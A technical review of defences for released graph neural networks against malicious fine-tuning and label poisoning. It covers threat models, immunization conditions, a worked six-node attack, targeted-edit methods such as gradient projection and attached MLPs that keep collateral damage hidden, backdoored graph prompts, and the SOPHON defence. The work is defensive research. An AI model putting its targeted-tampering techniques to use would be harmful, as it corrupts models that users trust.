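# Defending released graph neural networks against malicious fine-tuning on small labelled datasets

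## Graph neural networks, fine-tuning and what an attacker can do

A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions about a node or a whole graph by combining features along edges. Developers often train a GNN on a large dataset and publish its weights, the numbers set by training, so that others can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of labelled examples for their own task. An attacker who has the weights can also fine-tune the network towards outputs that its publisher or users would reject. Research on defences has concentrated on image and language models. No published work appears to test a defence against malicious fine-tuning of a GNN's released weights, so how far the existing results apply to graphs is an open question.

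### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) gives molecules, social platforms and power grids as examples. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. Each node has a feature vector, which for an atom might record its element and charge.

In node classification, the dataset is often one large graph, and the task is to label the unlabelled nodes. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, worked on citation networks, where nodes are documents and edges are citations. One of these networks, Cora, has 2,708 documents in seven classes, and they trained on only 20 labels per class. In graph classification, each example is a separate graph, such as a molecule labelled "toxic" or "not toxic".

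Most GNNs work by message passing, a scheme that Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, distilled from at least eight earlier models. Every node $v$ holds a vector $h_v$, which at the start is just its features. In each round the network computes a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up, and combines the sum with the node's old vector:

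$$h_v^{\text{new}}=U\Big(h_v,\ \sum_{u\in N(v)} M(h_v,h_u,e_{uv})\Big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{uv}$ holds the features of the edge between $u$ and $v$, such as the bond type. The message function $M$ and the update function $U$ are learned during training and may differ from round to round. After $k$ rounds, a node's vector depends on everything within $k$ edges of it. To make a prediction about the whole graph, a readout function pools the node vectors into one, for instance by averaging them.

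The graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling is a simple case. One layer is

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(S\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right),\qquad S=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

The adjacency matrix $A$ records which nodes share an edge. Adding the identity $I$ links each node to itself, and the diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ counts each node's links, including the link to itself. Multiplying by $S$ replaces each node's vector with a weighted mix of its own and its neighbours' vectors. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero.

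Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, removed $\sigma$ between the layers. The repeated multiplications by $S$ then collapse into one power, the weight matrices collapse into a single $W$, and the network becomes

$$F=S^K X,\qquad \text{logits}=FW$$

where $X$ stacks the features of all nodes. Row $v$ of $F$ contains the smoothed features of node $v$ after $K$ rounds, and row $v$ of $FW$ gives one score per class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. On the usual node-classification benchmarks this linear model performed about as well as the original, which makes it a reasonable stand-in when the full network is too tangled to analyse.

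A chain of three nodes, A–B–C, illustrates the smoothing. A starts with feature value 1, and B and C start with 0. Multiplying by $S$ once gives A 0.50, B 0.41 and C 0. Multiplying again raises C to 0.17, although no edge connects C to A. This mixing is why a few wrong labels can change predictions elsewhere in the graph.

The encoder is the part of a model that turns inputs into representations, and the head is the small classifier applied to those representations. In the linear GNN, the encoder is $F$, which has no trained weights, and the head is $W$. Fitting $W$ is logistic regression, which is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

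### Why developers release pretrained networks

In chemistry, labels are scarce because each one may require a laboratory experiment. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Strategies for Pre-training Graph Neural Networks*, therefore trained networks on plentiful data first. One of their methods hides the attributes of some atoms and trains the network to predict them from the surrounding structure. They then attached a linear classifier and continued training the whole model on the scarce labels. Their full recipe raised ROC-AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) by up to 9.4 percentage points over networks without pretraining. A cruder pretraining recipe gave worse results than no pretraining on 2 of 8 molecular datasets.

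CheMeleon is a recent example of such a release. Burns, Zalte and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors*, trained a message-passing network to predict 1,613 computable chemical descriptors for one million molecules. Its message-passing part has 8.7 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has. They published the weights, and Chemprop, a widely used chemistry package, can download them automatically. A user replaces the descriptor-predicting head with a new one and trains the whole network on molecules of interest. Across 28 benchmarks from the Polaris suite, CheMeleon was best or statistically tied for best on 75%, compared with 32% for Chemprop's standard network trained from random weights.

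The datasets used for adaptation can be very small. *MiniMol* (Kläser, Banaszewski and colleagues, 2024) adapted a GNN of 10 million parameters to 22 drug-property datasets, the smallest with 475 molecules. *RoFt-Mol* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used as few as 50 labelled molecules, because real projects can have fewer than a hundred. In a set of 50, ten wrong labels are a fifth of the adaptation data. Industry also adapts GNNs this way. *Multitask finetuning and acceleration of chemical pretrained models* (Adrian, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Merck and NVIDIA, fine-tuned pretrained GNNs for drug properties and published an accelerated implementation.

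Full fine-tuning updates the pretrained encoder and the head together to reduce the error on the new labels, while linear probing keeps the encoder fixed and trains only a linear head. Linear probing takes less computation and can perform almost as well. When Liu and colleagues adapted one pretrained network to eight classification datasets, with structurally different molecules in the training and test sets, full fine-tuning averaged an AUC of 73.8 and linear probing 71.5. Kläser and colleagues also kept their encoder fixed and trained a small nonlinear head in one to ten minutes per dataset on an ordinary processor, and an attacker could do this just as quickly.

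Prompt tuning freezes the pretrained network and learns an addition to its input, as the survey *Graph Prompting for Graph Learning Models* (2025) describes. *Learning and Editing Universal Graph Prompt Tuning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a version that adds the same vector $p$ to every node's input features. For the linear GNN with $W$ frozen, the logits become $FW+(S^K\mathbf 1)(p^\top W)$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The prompt pushes all nodes towards the same classes, though by different amounts, so it is poorly suited to changing the prediction for one chosen node.

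### Where the attacker stands

An attacker can download the weights, fine-tune them on labels of their own choosing, and pass the altered copy on under a familiar name. They may also keep the copy for their own use. Kläser and colleagues list chemical weapons and toxins among the possible misuses of their model. The publisher can act only before release, by choosing how to train the network and whether to publish a checksum or signature that lets users recognise the authentic file. The research outline *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety* explicitly assumes that the defender has no access to the model after release. The attacker can change the loss function, the optimiser and even the architecture.

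In a different case, a company runs the network on its own server, where users send in molecules and receive predictions, and an attacker breaks in and alters the stored weights. This defender is much better off, because the company still owns the machine and can keep a clean copy of the weights elsewhere, test the network on molecules with known answers, and restore the original. Users can do little of this because they see only the predictions.

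The third attacker poisons labels and never handles the weights. For example, a laboratory adapts a public GNN with measurements from several contractors, and one contractor supplies false toxicity labels for a family of compounds. The laboratory controls the training, so it can choose the encoder and the learning rule, limit how many labels it accepts from any one supplier, and pick a method that comes with a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change while the number of hostile labels stays under a stated limit. A commercial fine-tuning interface is similar in that the customer supplies the data and the provider runs the training, but there the customer may be the one who wants the harmful model.

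In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) group poisoning with harmful fine-tuning because both use data to corrupt a model. That describes the mechanism fairly, but who runs the training matters more for defence. A laboratory can change the learning rule it trains with, but the publisher of a model cannot change the one a stranger uses to fine-tune it.

All these attacks differ from the better-known ones that alter the input graph. In the linear GNN, the prediction is $S^K X W$. Fine-tuning and poisoning change $W$ (or, in a deeper network, the encoder's weights as well). An input attack changes only $S$ or $X$ at prediction time, for example by adding a fake citation or editing a node's features, so comparing the weights with a clean copy will not reveal it. A malicious prompt is a borderline case because the attacker trains it, as in fine-tuning, but it acts as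 a change to $X$, so the weight file would still match its checksum.

### Four conditions for immunization

Immunization means training a model before release so that harmful fine-tuning is slow or fails, while adaptation the publisher wants to allow still works. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets out the conditions a successful defence must meet for language models, and each has a natural counterpart for GNNs.

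**Resistance.** Let $M^*_t$ be the immunized model after $t$ steps of harmful training, $f$ a measure of harm, and $\phi$ the most harm the defender will accept. Strong resistance requires $f(M^*_t)\le\phi$ for every $t$. Under weak resistance, $f$ may eventually exceed $\phi$, but the defender tries to make this take as many steps as possible. For a GNN that screens molecules for toxicity, $f$ could be the share of toxic test molecules that the network classifies as safe, and $\phi$ could be that share before any attack. A tester would fine-tune on 50, 100 and 500 molecules with hostile labels and record the step at which $f$ first exceeds $\phi$. Rosati and colleagues recommend trying learning rates that range from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin it. They also ask for adaptive attacks, designed by someone who knows the defence, such as Newton's method against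 a defence designed against gradient descent. That attack is easy on a linear head, since second-order methods are standard for logistic regression, so counting only gradient steps would overstate the strength of such a defence.

**Stability** requires the immunized model to perform about as well as the original on harmless reference data before anyone fine-tunes it. For a node classifier, the measure is test accuracy on a graph like Cora. This condition hardly matters for CheMeleon, because the released network predicts descriptors that free software computes exactly, so it is useful only as a model to fine-tune.

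**Generalization.** The defender will not have the attacker's examples, so resistance must extend to harmful data not used in the immunization. Rosati and colleagues distinguish new samples from the same domain from samples of a different domain. For molecules, the easier, same-domain test would hold back some compounds from a toxicity assay. The harder, cross-domain test would immunize the model against attacks that use liver-toxicity labels, then attack it with heart-toxicity labels. In node classification, two disjoint sets of nodes in one graph still share information through their neighbours in $F$, so a second graph makes a cleaner test.

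**Trainability** requires the immunized model to reach about the same performance as the original on a harmless task, in about the same number of steps. Pretrained molecular encoders are released to be adapted, so this condition can hardly be optional for them, although Rosati and colleagues call it optional. Trainability is also hard to measure on small datasets. When Liu and colleagues fully fine-tuned one network to predict whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier, the AUC had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over five random seeds, enough to hide a moderate loss of trainability.

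Recent defences for language models offer only weak protection. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) measured resistance, retained ability and trainability for its method, BECON. The method slowed harmful fine-tuning but did not prevent it, and stronger resistance reduced overall performance.

### The limit set by training from scratch

Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch, because they assume this will stay too expensive for most people who want a capable language model. That assumption often fails for graph networks. *BiScale-GTR* (2026) reports pretraining a molecular graph model in 8 GPU-hours on one consumer graphics card. In *A Graph Laplacian Eigenvector-based Pre-training Method for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), pretraining on the ZINC molecule dataset and fine-tuning on every downstream task took 12 to 24 hours in total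 on one GPU.

This limits what any defence inside public weights can achieve. An attacker can either break the defence or train a new model, and will choose whichever takes less compute, so the defence cannot make an attack require more compute than training a new model. Larger models raise this limit, but not by much. For a compact model of atomic interactions, *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) reports 750 GPU-hours for pretraining and 35 for fine-tuning. An attacker who starts from scratch therefore needs 785 GPU-hours, about 22 times the 35 needed to fine-tune an undefended release. For BiScale-GTR, the same calculation gives a factor between 4 and 25, depending on the dataset. If someone else has published a comparable undefended model, the factor drops to about one.

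The attacker needs data to train the new model. This is a small obstacle for CheMeleon, because its training data and code are public. A company that pretrained on private measurements has more to protect, but an attacker with the weights can train a replacement using the model's outputs as labels.

An attacker sometimes does not need a pretrained network. In the comparison by Burns and colleagues, a random forest, a classical method built from many decision trees, was best or tied for best on 68% of the Polaris benchmarks, against 75% for CheMeleon. On those benchmarks, immunizing CheMeleon would hinder an attacker very little. A second suite, MoleculeACE, tests whether a model copes with small structural changes that sharply alter a molecule's activity. The random forest reached 50% there and CheMeleon 97%, so the pretrained weights were worth protecting.

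*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) gives a formal definition of immunization that requires linear probing to be harder on the immunized encoder than on the raw input. An attacker facing a perfect defence of this type can therefore discard the encoder and use the raw input instead. In the linear GNN, they would compute $F$ from the graph, which requires no secret information or training, and fit a new $W$.

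Strong resistance is therefore impossible against an attacker who may do anything with the file, including overwrite every layer with random numbers and retrain from scratch. Rosati and colleagues point to cryptographic schemes that block unauthorized changes to the weights, but a publisher who uses one is no longer making an open release. The same limit applies to the intruder on a server, who can replace the stored weights with a different model, so the operator has to rely on noticing the change. It does not apply to the contractor who supplies false labels, because the laboratory does the training and the contractor cannot substitute another model. Cheap computing does not help the contractor either. They need to supply more wrong labels, and the laboratory decides how many labels to accept.

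## How a few wrong labels change a graph network's predictions

Fine-tuning on a few wrong labels also changes the predictions for unlabelled nodes. For the linear GNN, we can calculate this effect exactly because the head $W$ holds all the trained weights. Deeper networks follow the same pattern only approximately.

### One gradient step on the head

Suppose an attacker supplies labels for a small set of nodes. Let $f_i$ be row $i$ of $F$, the smoothed features of node $i$. Let $p_i$ be the class probabilities the model currently gives that node, and let $y_i$ be its label, written as a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class, added up over the labelled nodes. Its derivative with respect to the logits of node $i$ is $p_i-y_i$. The logits are $f_iW$,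 so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_W L=\sum_i f_i^\top (p_i-y_i)$$

Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ subtracts $\eta$ times this matrix from $W$. The logits $z_v=f_vW$ of any node $v$, labelled or not, therefore change by

$$\Delta z_v=-\eta\sum_i (f_v\cdot f_i)\,(p_i-y_i)$$

The inner product $f_v\cdot f_i$ is large when nodes $v$ and $i$ have similar smoothed features. A wrong label on node $i$ therefore shifts the prediction for every such node $v$ towards the wrong class.

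The other factor, $p_i-y_i$, is the model's error on the label, which is why a few wrong labels can outweigh many right ones. If a two-class model is 95% sure of the correct class for a node, a correct label produces an error of 0.05 and a wrong label an error of 0.95, so the wrong label has 19 times the effect at the first step. This ratio shrinks as training continues, because the model starts to fit the wrong label and its errors on the correct ones grow.

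The same formula holds for linear probing on any frozen encoder, with $f_i$ as the encoder's output. In a molecular model, $f_i$ is the pooled vector of a whole molecule. No edges connect one molecule to another, so a false toxicity label affects predictions only for compounds whose vectors resemble the mislabelled compound's. If the head has a trainable bias term, every inner product grows by 1, and a wrong label shifts the predictions for all inputs a little, even those whose vectors are unlike the mislabelled input's.

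### A six-node example

A toy graph illustrates the formula. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and an edge joins node 3 to node 4. Nodes in the first triangle have features (1, 0) and belong to class A, and nodes in the second have features (0, 1) and belong to class B. Each node averages its features once with those of its neighbours, which is slightly simpler than multiplying by $S$. Nodes 1 and 2 keep (1, 0), but node 3 ends up with (0.75, 0.25) because it has a neighbour in the other triangle.

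With two classes, the head needs only one weight vector $w$. A node's score is $f\cdot w$, and a positive score means class A. The publisher releases $w=(2,-2)$, which classifies all six nodes correctly. The attacker labels node 1, and only node 1, as class B and takes gradient steps of size 1 on the logistic loss. Each step changes the first weight by

$$w_1\leftarrow w_1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-w_1}}$$

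The second weight stays at −2 because the second feature of node 1 is zero. The first weight goes from 2 to 1.119, then 0.365, then −0.225, with these effects on the scores:

| Node | Smoothed features | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, 0) | 2.000 | 1.119 | 0.365 | −0.225 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.000 | 0.339 | −0.226 | −0.669 |
| 4 | (0.25, 0.75) | −1.000 | −1.220 | −1.409 | −1.556 |
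| 5 and 6 | (0, 1) | −2.000 | −2.000 | −2.000 | −2.000 |

Node 3 flips after the second step, before the node that the attacker labelled. It moves only three quarters as far as node 1 at each step, but it started half as far from the boundary because of its link to node 4. Nodes 1 and 2 flip after the third step, so one wrong label has caused the network to misclassify half of the nodes. Nodes 4 to 6 never flip, no matter how many steps the attacker takes, because class B is correct for them.

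The edges explain only part of this. A classifier using the raw features would also have misclassified nodes 1, 2 and 3, all at the third step because their raw features are identical. Smoothing caused node 3 to be misclassified earlier. It also gave nodes 1 and 4 overlapping features, although they are two edges apart and their raw features have nothing in common.

### Broad and targeted attacks

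In a broad attack, the attacker tries to make the network misclassify as many nodes as possible. This takes little care, but anyone who measures the altered model's accuracy will notice. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to change one prediction, such as the class of one account in a fraud-detection graph, and leave the rest alone. A user who tests the altered copy on a thousand nodes would see accuracy change by at most 0.1 percentage points.

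In the toy graph, an attacker targeting node 3 could stop after the second step, when node 3 is the only wrong prediction, but this requires good timing. Adding a correct label is more dependable. If the attacker labels node 3 as B and node 1, correctly, as A, then the prediction for node 3 flips after five steps instead of two, and the score of nodes 1 and 2 never drops below about 0.7. As the first weight falls, the error on node 1 grows and cancels most of the further change to that weight. The second weight, which does not affect node 1, keeps falling until the prediction for node 3 flips.

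An attacker cannot flip node 1's prediction without also flipping node 2's, because the two nodes have the same smoothed features and every head gives them the same score. Retraining the encoder would not help, since the two nodes also occupy equivalent positions in the graph. Real nodes are rarely identical, but the closer a target is to its neighbours in $F$, the larger the weights needed to separate them and the more steps the attack takes.

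### Training the encoder as well

In full fine-tuning the encoder changes too, so $f_v$ is no longer fixed. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *How Graph Neural Networks Learn*, give the general form of the update. For a squared loss and a small learning rate, the output $g$ at node $v$ changes by

$$\Delta g(v)=\eta\sum_i \Theta_t(v,i)\,\big(y_i-g(i)\big)$$

Here $\Theta_t$ is the neural tangent kernel. For two nodes, it is the inner product of the gradients of their outputs with respect to all the weights, so it measures how much a weight update that changes one output also changes the other. When only a linear head trains, $\Theta_t(v,i)$ equals $f_v\cdot f_i$ and stays fixed. In a deep network it changes during training, so the first step no longer determines the effect of later steps.

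Yang and colleagues derived this kernel for very wide GNNs and found that each message-passing layer multiplies it by the adjacency matrix on both sides, so two nodes become similar when their neighbours are similar. For a linear GNN in which each node's only feature is its own identity, the kernel is $S^{2K}$, so a label can affect nodes up to $2K$ edges away. With two rounds of message passing, a label can affect nodes up to four edges away.

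They then removed the network and passed the errors directly along the edges. This procedure has no trained weights, yet it reached 70.1% accuracy on ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of about 169,000 papers, compared with 71.7% for a trained GNN. Errors spreading over the graph can therefore explain much of what a GNN learns from its labels, and they spread the same way whether or not the labels are true.

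The closest experimental evidence on full fine-tuning comes from model editing, where a developer corrects a single mistake in a trained network. In *Editable Graph Neural Network for Node Classifications*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained several networks, picked a validation node the network had misclassified, and ran gradient descent on that node's correct label alone until the prediction changed. They repeated this for 50 separate edits and averaged the test accuracy. For comparison, they edited a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which uses each node's own features and ignores the edges.

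| Dataset | GCN before | GCN after one edit | MLP before | MLP after one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 89.4% | 84.4% | 71.8% | 68.3% |
| Flickr | 51.2% | 13.9% | 46.8% | 36.7% |
| Reddit | 95.5% | 75.2% | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.2% | 23.7% | 52.7% | 45.2% |

On ogbn-arxiv, an edit using one label lowered the accuracy of the graph convolutional network (GCN) by 46 points and that of the MLP by about 7. Each edit of the GCN took 0.66 seconds on average on one graphics card. Liu and colleagues attribute the GCN's drop to message passing, and their analysis of a one-layer GCN traces it to the inner product of smoothed features. Averaging over neighbours makes the nodes more alike, so a change aimed at one node disturbs more of the others.

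These edits were benign and used true labels, but the update is computed the same way as in an attack, because in both cases the label contradicts the model's prediction. A false label on a node that the model classifies correctly and confidently would start with a larger error and might do more harm, but the experiment did not test this. The damage also varied greatly, with a standard deviation of about 17 points on ogbn-arxiv and an average loss of only 3.3 points on Coauthor-CS, a co-authorship network.

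For a broad attack, then, one label may be plenty. A targeted attack has to avoid this collateral damage, and editing research has developed tools that would serve an attacker just as well. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Rewiring for Editable Graph Neural Network Training*, compute two gradients: $g_{\text{tg}}$ for the loss on the target node and $g_{\text{tr}}$ for the loss on the original training nodes. If their inner product is negative, a step that helps the target harms the training nodes, so the method removes the conflicting part:

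$$g=g_{\text{tg}}-\frac{g_{\text{tg}}\cdot g_{\text{tr}}}{\lVert g_{\text{tr}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{tr}}$$

(The full method also shrinks the result by a constant factor.) This plays the same role as the correct label on node 1 in the toy graph. A stronger version splits the training nodes into several groups and protects each separately. On Cora, it cut the average accuracy loss from 5.03 points to 0.56 and still changed the target in 98% of cases. It helped much less with a GCN on Amazon Photo, a network of products that people buy together, where the loss fell from 65 points to 44.

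Another method removes most of the remaining accuracy loss. Liu and colleagues freeze the GNN, attach a small MLP that reads only a node's own features, and train just the MLP, so that the edit cannot spread through message passing. When Jiang and colleagues combined this with their stronger method, every edit on Amazon Photo succeeded and average accuracy did not fall. Someone who has downloaded the weights can add such an MLP, although a user who compares the architecture with the original could spot it.

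Repeated edits are harder to hide because they reduce accuracy more. With the attached MLP alone, one edit to GraphSAGE, another common GNN, lowered accuracy on ogbn-arxiv by 0.64 points, but a sequence of edits lowered it by up to 20 points.

### Homophily

In many graphs, linked nodes tend to share a class, as when papers mostly cite others in their own field. This property is called homophily. Yang and colleagues argue that GNNs generalise well on such graphs because errors spread along edges, so a label mostly affects nodes that should have the same label. A false label affects the same nodes, and it is wrong for most of them. In a heterophilic graph, where neighbours often differ in class, a false label affects a mix of nodes and may be right for some of them. Correct labels also mislead the network on these graphs, so it has less accuracy to lose.

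Experiments on label poisoning give a rough idea of how much a few wrong labels reduce accuracy, though they train the network from random weights instead of fine-tuning a released one. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) tests two attacks from *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024): NTK, which chooses its flips between two classes, and SMulti, which works across all classes. On Cora ML, a homophilic citation network, flipping 10% of the training labels (28 labels) reduced accuracy from 82.7% to 64.7% under NTK and 66.7% under SMulti. Flipping 30% reduced it to 46.3% and 35.6%, respectively.

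Accuracy on Actor, a heterophilic network linking actors who appear together, started at 29.4%. Flipping 10% of its labels lowered accuracy to 27.3% under NTK and 20.0% under SMulti. SMulti removed about a third of the original accuracy, compared with a fifth on Cora ML, so heterophily does not reliably protect a network.

Homophily helps a defender, because a label that disagrees with its neighbours' labels looks suspicious. CoLAT, a defence proposed by Bissessur and colleagues, trains a second network to place linked nodes with the same label close together, then scores each labelled node by how badly it fits its surroundings. It gives the worst-fitting nodes whichever new label most increases the classifier's loss, retrains the classifier on the new labels, and repeats the cycle. In a run with 28 flipped labels on Cora ML, CoLAT restored 10 of them, changed 7 to other wrong classes, and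 flipped 13 labels that had been correct, but accuracy still rose by 12 points. Using the second network only once, to filter labels before training, helped far less.

On Actor, CoLAT recovered about four points against SMulti at 10% poisoning and nothing against NTK, as expected on a graph where a node's neighbours are little help in predicting its class. CoLAT also requires control over training, so it could help the laboratory with a dishonest contractor but could not help a publisher.

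Small labelled sets are the most vulnerable to wrong labels. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019) found in experiments that label propagation, an older method that spreads labels over a graph without a neural network, generally resisted false labels better when more nodes were labelled, since correct labels elsewhere can make up for the false ones. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) reports that flipping a single well-chosen label cut a GCN's accuracy by 50% on the Karate Club network, a standard 34-person example. On a reduced version of Cora ML, one flip cut accuracy by over 17%.

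These are worst cases, and a careless attacker would do less damage. Published attack results also warrant some caution. *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2023) reports that in some settings the leading attacks did no better than flipping labels at random. Correcting the evaluation changed measured performance on Cora ML by up to 19 points.

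### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have fine-tuned a released GNN on hostile labels and reported the label counts and accuracies. Defences against this attack also appear to be untested on GNNs.

Research on attacking GNNs has mostly studied changes to the graph rather than to the labels. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments with eight defences and seven attacks, all of which add or remove edges or alter node features. Immunization research has studied harmful fine-tuning, but mostly on other kinds of model. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned protected image and language models in many ways.

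Several studies come close to measuring how easily hostile labels overwrite a graph network's good behaviour. In *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* (2024), the attacker hides a backdoor in a graph prompt before releasing it, and the user's honest fine-tuning may erase it. The attack therefore trains the prompt so that the backdoor survives small changes. This is a warning for anyone who downloads a prompt, but the study does not measure the effect of hostile labels. Defenders also fine-tune GNNs to remove backdoors, and *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) reports that this takes a large amount of clean data.

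*GPromptShield* (2026) defends prompt tuning with as few as five labelled examples per class, close to the small datasets at issue here, but its attacker poisons the graph. In *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026), the attacker adds nodes to the training graph and later demands their deletion, as privacy law allows. The model's owner then unwittingly ruins its accuracy by updating the weights to remove the nodes' influence. Both attackers act through data that the defender processes, rather than by modifying a released weight file.

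The missing experiment would take very little work, because the editing study already does most of it. That study runs gradient descent on one chosen label in a trained GNN and measures test accuracy before and after. Replacing the true labels with false ones, and increasing their number from one to fifty, would give the first direct measurement of their effect. Running the experiment on a pretrained molecular network matters more, because those are the models that developers release, and the large losses above all come from node classification, where edges connect the labelled examples to the rest.

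## SOPHON: training a model against simulated fine-tuning

A publisher loses control of a model once it is released, but can simulate attacks on it beforehand. The publisher fine-tunes copies of the model as an attacker would, measures how well each attack works, and adjusts the original weights until the attacks stop working. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a method for image models and calls its goal non-fine-tunable learning. The paper does not test the method on graph networks.

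SOPHON has two aims. Intactness means the model performs about as well as before in its original domain, the one it was trained for. Non-fine-tunability means fine-tuning it in a restricted domain takes at least as much effort as training a new model from scratch. The publisher chooses the restricted domain and must have sample data from it. Deng and colleagues wanted to prevent uses such as guessing people's sexual orientation or generating sexually explicit images.

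### Earlier methods

Earlier research tried to stop a model from working on certain data, but did not consider fine-tuning on that data. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to do well on one domain and badly on another. Their loss takes the error on the first domain, subtracts a capped multiple of the error on the second, and rewards the network for representing the two domains differently. With ordinary training on digits with coloured backgrounds, a network classified plain handwritten digits with 97.0% accuracy. Non-transferable training cut that to 11.7%. The protection disappears once an attacker has labels for the restricted domain. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a model protected this way, it reached 84.4% accuracy in that domain, compared with 84.8% for an unprotected model.

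Simulated fine-tuning also predates SOPHON. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) used it on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The goal was a model that could recognise a person's profession from a short biography but was useless for identifying their gender. After training against simulated attackers who took 16 steps each, the model gave a real attacker almost no advantage over starting from random weights, even though that attacker could take up to 1,000 steps. A version trained without the simulated steps had no visible effect on the attack, so the protection came from those steps, at least on this small model.

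### The training loop

SOPHON looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb E_{\phi,\;x\sim A}\,\mathcal L\big(\phi(f_\theta)(x)\big)\;+\;\mu\,\mathbb E_{x\sim S}\,\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $\phi$ is a fine-tuning procedure that an attacker might use, $A$ is the restricted domain and $S$ the original one. The first term rewards a high loss after the attack, the second a low loss on the original task, and $\mu$ sets the balance. No formula gives the result of fine-tuning, so the algorithm has to run it:

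1. Copy the current weights and draw an attack at random. The learning rate ranges from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ and the batch size from 50 to 250, and the attacker either keeps the last layer or replaces it with random numbers.
2. Train the copy on restricted data for 50 steps with Adam, a common optimiser. After every step, measure the copy's loss on a separate batch of restricted data.
3. Add up these losses over all steps and all simulated attackers, and update the original weights so that the attackers do worse.
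4. Update the original weights on a batch from the original domain with the ordinary loss.
5. Repeat 800 times.

Deng and colleagues ran one simulated attacker on each of three large GPUs, which comes to about 120,000 simulated steps.

The update in step 3 is the expensive part. Suppose an attacker takes a single step on a batch $R$, from $\theta$ to $\theta'=\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal L_R(\theta)$, and the defender measures the loss on another batch $T$. By the chain rule,

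$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal L_T(\theta')=\big(I-\eta H_R(\theta)\big)\,\nabla\mathcal L_T(\theta')$$

where $H_R$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss. Fifty steps produce a product of fifty such factors. Deng and colleagues drop the Hessian, so they compute the gradient at the attacker's weights and apply it directly to the original ones. This is much cheaper, but it ignores how the curvature of the loss affects the attack, which is what curvature-based immunization tries to control. They acknowledge that the shortcut may make the algorithm less accurate.

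### Why ordinary cross-entropy fails

Maximizing the cross-entropy loss is the obvious way to make the attacker do worse, but it can make training unstable because the loss has no upper limit and its gradient grows as the model gets worse. The gradient with respect to the logits is the model's error, so if the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the gradient on that class's logit grows from 0.1 to 0.99. In the failed runs that Deng and colleagues show, the loss jumped abruptly or stopped being a valid number.

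Deng and colleagues replace it with a loss that they can minimise. Inverse cross-entropy is $-\log(1-\hat y_c)$, where $\hat y_c$ is the probability of the correct class $c$. Its gradient on that class's logit is $\hat y_c$, so in the same example it shrinks from 0.9 to 0.01 and training settles down. The alternative loss pushes the output towards equal probabilities for all $C$ classes, and its gradient for class $i$ is $\hat y_i-1/C$. They used the two losses more than 200 times without seeing instability.

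The choice of loss also determines which tasks the defence blocks. Inverse cross-entropy needs labels and suppresses one task, such as classifying faces by race, while still allowing other tasks on the same photographs. The uniform loss needs no labels, but it suppresses every classification task on those inputs.

Inverse cross-entropy has a weakness when there are only two classes. A model that always avoids the right answer has still learned it, and an attacker can swap the two outputs. A toxicity classifier that was wrong 99% of the time would then be right 99% of the time. Henderson and colleagues noticed this problem in their own method and let the simulated attacker refit a final linear layer before they measured the loss. SOPHON's results may also show the problem. In one test with a very low learning rate, the attacked model scored 1.0% on a ten-class task where guessing gives 10%,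 so it must have retained information about the correct class.

### Results on image models

For the main test, Deng and colleagues pretrained CAFormer, a classifier with 53.9 million parameters, on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. The restricted domain was CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. They used half of its training images for the defence and the other half for the attack, which ran for 20 epochs (passes through the data).

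| | Unprotected | Non-transferable learning | SOPHON |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, before fine-tuning | 99.6% | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10, whole model fine-tuned | 84.8% | 84.4% | 15.2% |
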